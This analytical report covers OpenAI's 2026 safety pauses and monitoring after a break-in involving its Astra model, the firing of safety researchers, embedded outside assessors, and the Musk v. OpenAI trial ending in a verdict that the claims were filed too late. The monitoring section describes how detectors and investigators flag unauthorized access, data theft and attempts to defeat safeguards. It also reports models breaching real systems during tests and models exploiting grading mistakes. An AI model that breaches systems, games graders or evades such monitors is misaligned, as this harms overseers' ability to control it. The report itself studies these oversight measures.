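OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company put its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It disconnected risky experiments from the internet and required stronger isolation for any program a model had written. On 18 August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of Astra experiments to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first.

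It also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which a model could use tools. The new system works in stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, meaning each small piece of text it produces, and flag anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators, which use more compute, examine what the model did and whatever reasoning it wrote down. They look for unauthorized access, theft of data, destructive acts and attempts to defeat safeguards.
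3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Leike and Sutskever had proposed nearly the same thing in 2023. Three years later OpenAI ran such a system on its most capable models during training. This strongly supports Kolter's claim that other teams had continued some of Superalignment's research.

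OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company's 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but that computing power was meant for alignment research. Monitoring can detect when a misaligned model misbehaves, but it doesn't make the next model behave better.

OpenAI also reported alignment research. It was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models, and improving the reward models that score answers to better detect unsafe behavior. It was also training models to be more honest about what they had done and trying to stop them from exploiting mistakes in how it graded them. The company said it now required stronger evidence that a model was aligned throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI was putting more compute into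 understanding how its systems reason and act.

Much of this came after a break-in. OpenAI told reporters that it was part of a broader tightening of standards and not just a reaction to Hugging Face, but its own account of the pauses begins immediately after the incident. A better-funded Superalignment team might have had the monitoring ready by July, but keeping a research team is evidently no guarantee against this kind of accident. Anthropic had continued its long-term alignment research, and Axios reports that Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests.

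Astra was also the first real test of OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. The company stopped some work and let other work continue once it met the new security rules. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it the same week with stronger safeguards, less than four weeks after the first warning.

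That is a short time to write and meet the company's strictest safety standard, and OpenAI did both itself. But the pauses were expensive. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused great cost and delays to its research, and a company that had given up on safety would have had little reason to accept them. What OpenAI did that August is hard to reconcile with Business Insider's summary of Campbell's view, that the company was abandoning its commitment to safety, but it is consistent with her own narrower claim about long-term work.

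A harder test may be coming. Christiano notes that OpenAI predicts it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Under the 2025 framework, that capability would be Critical for self-improvement, and OpenAI would again have to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, already describes protections for each stage of a model's life, including isolated environments during research, monitoring when staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse after release. This partly corrects the old emphasis on release, but rewriting the framework now also makes it easier to change the standard before a model reaches it.

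### The dismissals and the outside assessors

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three denied mishandling information in an open letter a week later. They addressed it to the Safety Advisory Group and Kolter's Safety and Security Committee, among others, so his committee received a complaint about how OpenAI treats the people it relies on for warnings.

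Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

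OpenAI replied that it had acted after an investigation. It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still, in good faith, tell it something the company has forbidden. The dispute depends on what the three shared and what their instructions allowed, and neither side has published enough to establish either. If the messages do contain sensitive information, OpenAI has a good reason not to release them. For now, the dismissals are poor evidence that OpenAI punishes people for caring about safety.

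They are better evidence of a problem that exists no matter who was right. The researchers wrote that communications about the firings had left their old colleagues "afraid to speak" or to work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI a week earlier. Employees who work with evaluators need to know what the rules allow them to share. If they know only that three colleagues broke those rules, the cautious ones will share less than they are allowed to, and an evaluator investigating the next accident may not get the information it needs.

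Balesni's departure is particularly awkward because he was working to preserve developers' ability to read the reasoning that models write out. OpenAI's new monitors depend partly on that ability, and developers can lose it if they train models in ways that make the reasoning more misleading or harder to follow. OpenAI may have others who can take over, but it dismissed him within two months of expanding a safeguard that relies on his specialty.

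The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. On 16 November OpenAI announced a first step, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and can talk to employees. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, a way to resolve disputes and waiting periods for publication.

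Altman had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appears much more restrictive. After a summer of break-ins, OpenAI has an obvious reason to limit who can access its most capable models. But assessors who may examine only what the company has agreed to in advance are unlikely to find problems the company has not thought of.

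The assessors could still give directors information about the company's models that does not come from its chief executive, which Toner and McCauley said they lacked. They will not replace Campbell's old team, because OpenAI has asked them about its models, not about how much power those models might give the company.

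## How the court treated the safety evidence

The jurors in Oakland had to decide whether OpenAI had broken the terms of Musk's gifts, whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly gained from them, and whether Musk had sued in time. Campbell's testimony could matter only if it helped answer one of these questions, because the jurors were not asked whether OpenAI had been careful enough with AI.

### What Musk had to prove

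On 15 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to rule for OpenAI without a trial. Her order, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), lists three elements of a charitable trust. The donor must show an intention to create one, there must be property to put in it, and its purpose must be charitable. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift to a hospital for medical research does, even though the hospital does research anyway.

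OpenAI argued that Musk's $38 million was a general gift. Musk said he gave it on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, meaning that it would publish its technology for others to use. Neither condition mentions safety, so even if Musk did attach them, closing a safety team did not obviously break either one.

Musk's lawyers had to present safety as part of OpenAI's wider purpose. The January ruling quotes the founders' agreement that "safety should be a first-class requirement". It also quotes the 2019 announcement in which OpenAI promised to put safe and beneficial AGI ahead of investors' returns. In his closing argument, Molo said that OpenAI's founding charter required it to prioritize safety and that Altman and Brockman had failed to do so, Bloomberg Government reported.

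OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to enforce a trust. He had given the money through a sponsoring charity and through donor-advised funds, which legally own what donors put into them. For a long time, only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor now can too, and that Musk did not lose this right by giving through an intermediary.

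To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that the defendants had received a benefit and unjustly kept it at his expense. His claim relied on an implied agreement with OpenAI, so it also depended on what he and OpenAI had understood when he gave the money.

For his claim against Microsoft, Musk had to prove that the company actually knew of a breach of duty, rather than vaguely suspecting one, and gave substantial help. His best evidence was a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. Gonzalez Rogers thought this and similar evidence justified a trial. Campbell's low opinion of Microsoft's commitment to safety was not evidence of what Microsoft knew about Musk's gifts, so it did not bear on this claim.

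### Where Campbell's evidence fitted

Campbell's testimony could help Musk show that OpenAI's mission included safety, but the founders' words were better evidence of that, and OpenAI hardly denied it. Her testimony was more useful for showing whether OpenAI had departed from the mission, because she had seen it close a team whose work she thought the mission needed.

Campbell could not testify to the terms of Musk's donations, because she joined OpenAI in mid-2021 and he had made his last payment, toward its rent, on 14 September 2020. Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he had not heard of any conditions on the donations, according to KTVU. This part of the case was in doubt even before the trial. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", Law360 reported.

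Campbell's testimony became more important to Musk's lawyers because they could not use a better-known complaint. They wanted to introduce posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) does not name him, but the date and description match Leike's posts about safety and "shiny products". Gonzalez Rogers excluded the posts as hearsay, meaning statements offered as proof of what they say but made outside court, where the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made them.

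Musk's lawyers replied that they wanted the posts for a different purpose, to show that he had had no reason to discover OpenAI's transformation sooner. She pointed out that Musk had already said he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had changed, and hired lawyers that year to investigate. Musk would have needed Leike to testify to use his account as evidence of what had happened at OpenAI. Campbell testified in court, so the jury could hear a similar complaint from her.

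### Schizer's opinions on assumed facts

Campbell was a fact witness, so her role was to tell the jury what she saw, heard or did. An expert may give opinions about events he had no part in, and may assume facts that someone else has to prove, if the judge finds him qualified and his method reliable. Campbell's view that the mission would be difficult to achieve without the teams was an opinion, but it came from her own work. She could not tell the jury what a responsible charity should have done about the teams.

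Musk's lawyers used David Schizer for that. He had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years, and had never testified as an expert before. Molo described events that he expected to prove, and Schizer said what they would mean if they had happened. On the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, as Piedmont Exedra reported it, the reasoning went as follows:

1. Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one.
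2. AI safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission.
3. A nonprofit's directors must make sure that its officers serve the mission.
4. The board therefore should not have tolerated Altman's conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

The weak point is the first step, which combines two allegations. Murati's testimony supports the allegation that Altman made a false statement about a safety review, but contradicts the allegation that the review never happened. Schizer's opinion could still hold, since a board should not accept false statements about safety reviews either, but it would then be about Altman's honesty rather than the release of an unchecked model.

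The alleged test in India would have fit Molo's assumption better, because in that test a model may have reached users before its review. But Microsoft ran the test, and Gonzalez Rogers had barred Schizer from discussing Microsoft's conduct in its dealings with OpenAI. Musk's side had conceded that Schizer's expert report did not cover that subject. Schizer could still have commented on Altman's alleged failure to tell the directors about the test.

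OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman eleven days after the company announced GPT-4 Turbo, partly because they did not trust what he told them. By Schizer's account of a board's duties, they acted largely as they should have, and his criticism applies better to the decision to reinstate Altman.

Even if the jury accepted all of Schizer's testimony, it would have shown only that OpenAI had departed from good nonprofit practice, not that OpenAI had broken the terms of Musk's gifts. OpenAI's experts focused on structure and money. KTVU reported that Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, called for-profit affiliates "pretty much the norm" for large nonprofits, and that John Coates of Harvard stressed how much the charity's assets had grown. Neither point addresses a complaint about safety reviews, but OpenAI did not have to address that complaint if the gifts had no terms.

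### What the jury could hear about the dangers of AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the only expert Musk called to address AI technology directly. Before the trial he offered four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more investment and more progress in understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm to society.
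- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks.
- The risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

In her pretrial order, Gonzalez Rogers allowed the first three and excluded the fourth. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Musk's lawyers confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on what others have said. She also thought the estimates would prejudice the jury more than they would inform it.

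OpenAI had asked the judge to exclude Russell altogether, partly because he had no opinion on the company's safety practices. She refused, writing that his views on the dangers of AI could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. Her ruling weakens Lopatto's objection to Campbell, because if general testimony about AI risk was relevant, so was testimony from someone who had worked on that risk at OpenAI.

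Molo tried to reopen the subject on 30 April, before the jury came in. He told the judge, "We all could die because of AI," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," though she accepted that there were risks and that a federal court might one day hold a trial about them.

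She also commented on Musk's own position, but reports differ on her wording. According to NTD, she called it ironic that Musk was "eviscerating" a company in the same field. KQED, as quoted in eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026), reported the word as "creating". "Creating" makes more sense, because her point was that he warned about AI while building it at xAI.

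Russell told jurors on 4 May about cybersecurity threats, misaligned systems and the pressure that builds when developers think the first to reach AGI will win everything. He described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", eWeek reported, but he had not assessed OpenAI's internal safety policies. Musk therefore had an expert to explain the danger and a former employee to describe the two disbanded teams, but no independent expert to assess whether OpenAI's remaining safety work was good enough. Kolter did address that question, but he was an OpenAI director.

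Judge Gonzalez Rogers limited evidence about xAI in a similar way. Musk wanted to exclude evidence about its business practices, its February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets and its chatbot, Grok. She ruled that his involvement in xAI was highly relevant because the jury had to judge his credibility and financial motives, but she would not allow a "mini-trial" about the company.

Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, used this latitude to suggest that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading such things does not make a reader racist or sexist, Axios reported. Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety protocols, and Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe. xAI also seeks profit, so it fails the same standard. By the end of the trial, the jury had good reason to doubt Musk's motives, but it had not heard enough to judge whether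 OpenAI or xAI was safer.

Some of the limits hurt OpenAI. Its witnesses could say that they had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but could not add that neither had objected to the 2025 restructuring. They could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had independently investigated it. Gonzalez Rogers was evidently unwilling to let either side support its case with the judgments of people the other side could not question.

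### The deadline

A statute of limitations starts to run when a person discovers a wrong or should have discovered it, so proving that he was unaware would not help Musk if a reasonable person in his position would have found out. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026) gives the dates in the jury instructions. The date for Microsoft is later because Musk added the company to the suit in November 2024.

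| Claim | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | 14 November 2021 |

OpenAI had plenty of evidence from before those dates. Musk testified that he began to suspect he was "being swindled" in 2017. Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk then asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

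That last comment is especially hard to explain away because it closely resembles his later complaint and he made it nearly a year before the earliest deadline.

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him too little. Altman's draft announcement described a company whose investors "should never expect a profit", and nothing in the record showed that Altman had told Musk that the cap on profits was above $250 billion or that OpenAI was moving nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk said he discovered the breach only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) adds his argument that the breach was not complete until that deal removed the cap. Gonzalez Rogers had found this plausible enough to leave to a jury.

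Musk complained that OpenAI had stopped being open and nonprofit, which made it harder for him to show that he had sued in time, because that change was visibly under way by 2019. A claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to keep doing long-term safety research might have been timely. Nearly everything Campbell described came after August 2021, nobody could have sued over the closure of Superalignment before May 2024, and California courts sometimes let each new breach of a continuing duty start its own limitations period. But Musk would have had to prove that he gave money on the condition that OpenAI continue this research, and he had testified to two other conditions.

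### The verdict

Federal courts seldom use advisory juries. Judges traditionally decide claims about trusts themselves, but they may ask a jury for its view.

She gave the jurors a form with eight questions. According to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), the first ones were about whether Musk had brought his claims too late, and the answers could make the rest unnecessary. On Monday 18 May, while they deliberated, she began hearing evidence on remedies. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had testified for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to say the jurors had finished.

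The jurors answered only two questions, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). They found unanimously that the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims were filed too late. Following the form's instructions, they then skipped the questions about whether each defendant was at fault.

Press accounts differ on why the claim against Microsoft failed. Daily Journal wrote that the jury cleared Microsoft on limitations grounds as well, while Local News Matters reported that the claim failed because the trust claim had failed. The second account fits better with two answers on the form and with the judge's instruction that clearing OpenAI would also clear Microsoft.

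After adopting the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers said of the jury's decision on timing, "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

### Why a late claim leaves the safety evidence undecided

The verdict cannot show whether the jury believed Campbell or discussed her at all. Jurors who thought Musk should have known about his complaint by August 2021 would have given the same answer on the form whether they believed everything she said and thought OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or thought she was mistaken and that OpenAI took safety more seriously than ever.

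The jurors could decide when Musk should have known the facts he complained about without deciding whether those facts amounted to a breach, so their verdict doesn't imply that OpenAI had broken a trust by 2021.

Both sides described the verdict in their own favor. Savitt told reporters that it was "not a technical decision" but a substantive one. He had a point, because the jurors had to weigh evidence about what Musk knew, and they rejected his claim that he could not have known before 2023. But Savitt also said they had found that Musk's stories were "not facts", which goes well beyond what they wrote on the form. Molo was more accurate in saying that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", although his belief that Musk would have won on that question is unproven. MLex's summary misleadingly describes a verdict that OpenAI "did not breach" the trust, when the jury found OpenAI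 not liable because Musk had sued too late.

The jury decided only that Musk had waited too long to sue, so it skipped other questions, including Microsoft's role and OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands", the argument that a court should not help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. Law360 reported that this defense concerned Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival AI business. Neither laboratory therefore got a ruling on its conduct, and an attorney general who thought OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose could still bring a case.

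### The appeal

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) suggests that he had already appealed, but the article reports only his announcement that he would.

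Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle to win an appeal, Fortune reported. Appeal judges usually defer to a trial court on facts, such as when a person should have known something, and reconsider only questions of law. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's own findings. Law360 expected her to set those out in a written ruling, which would give Musk's lawyers something more specific to challenge than the two boxes the jury ticked.

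The rest of the lawsuit may also have delayed an appeal. In January 2026 a second group of claims was still undecided, including antitrust and false advertising claims against the defendants and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. A party in federal court normally cannot appeal until every claim is resolved, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them. As of December 2026, neither a separate judgment from Gonzalez Rogers nor an appeal by Musk had been confirmed.

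If Musk appealed and won on the deadline issue, the case would probably return to the trial court to decide the questions the jury skipped. Campbell's testimony could then matter, but only if Musk first showed that his gifts came with conditions.
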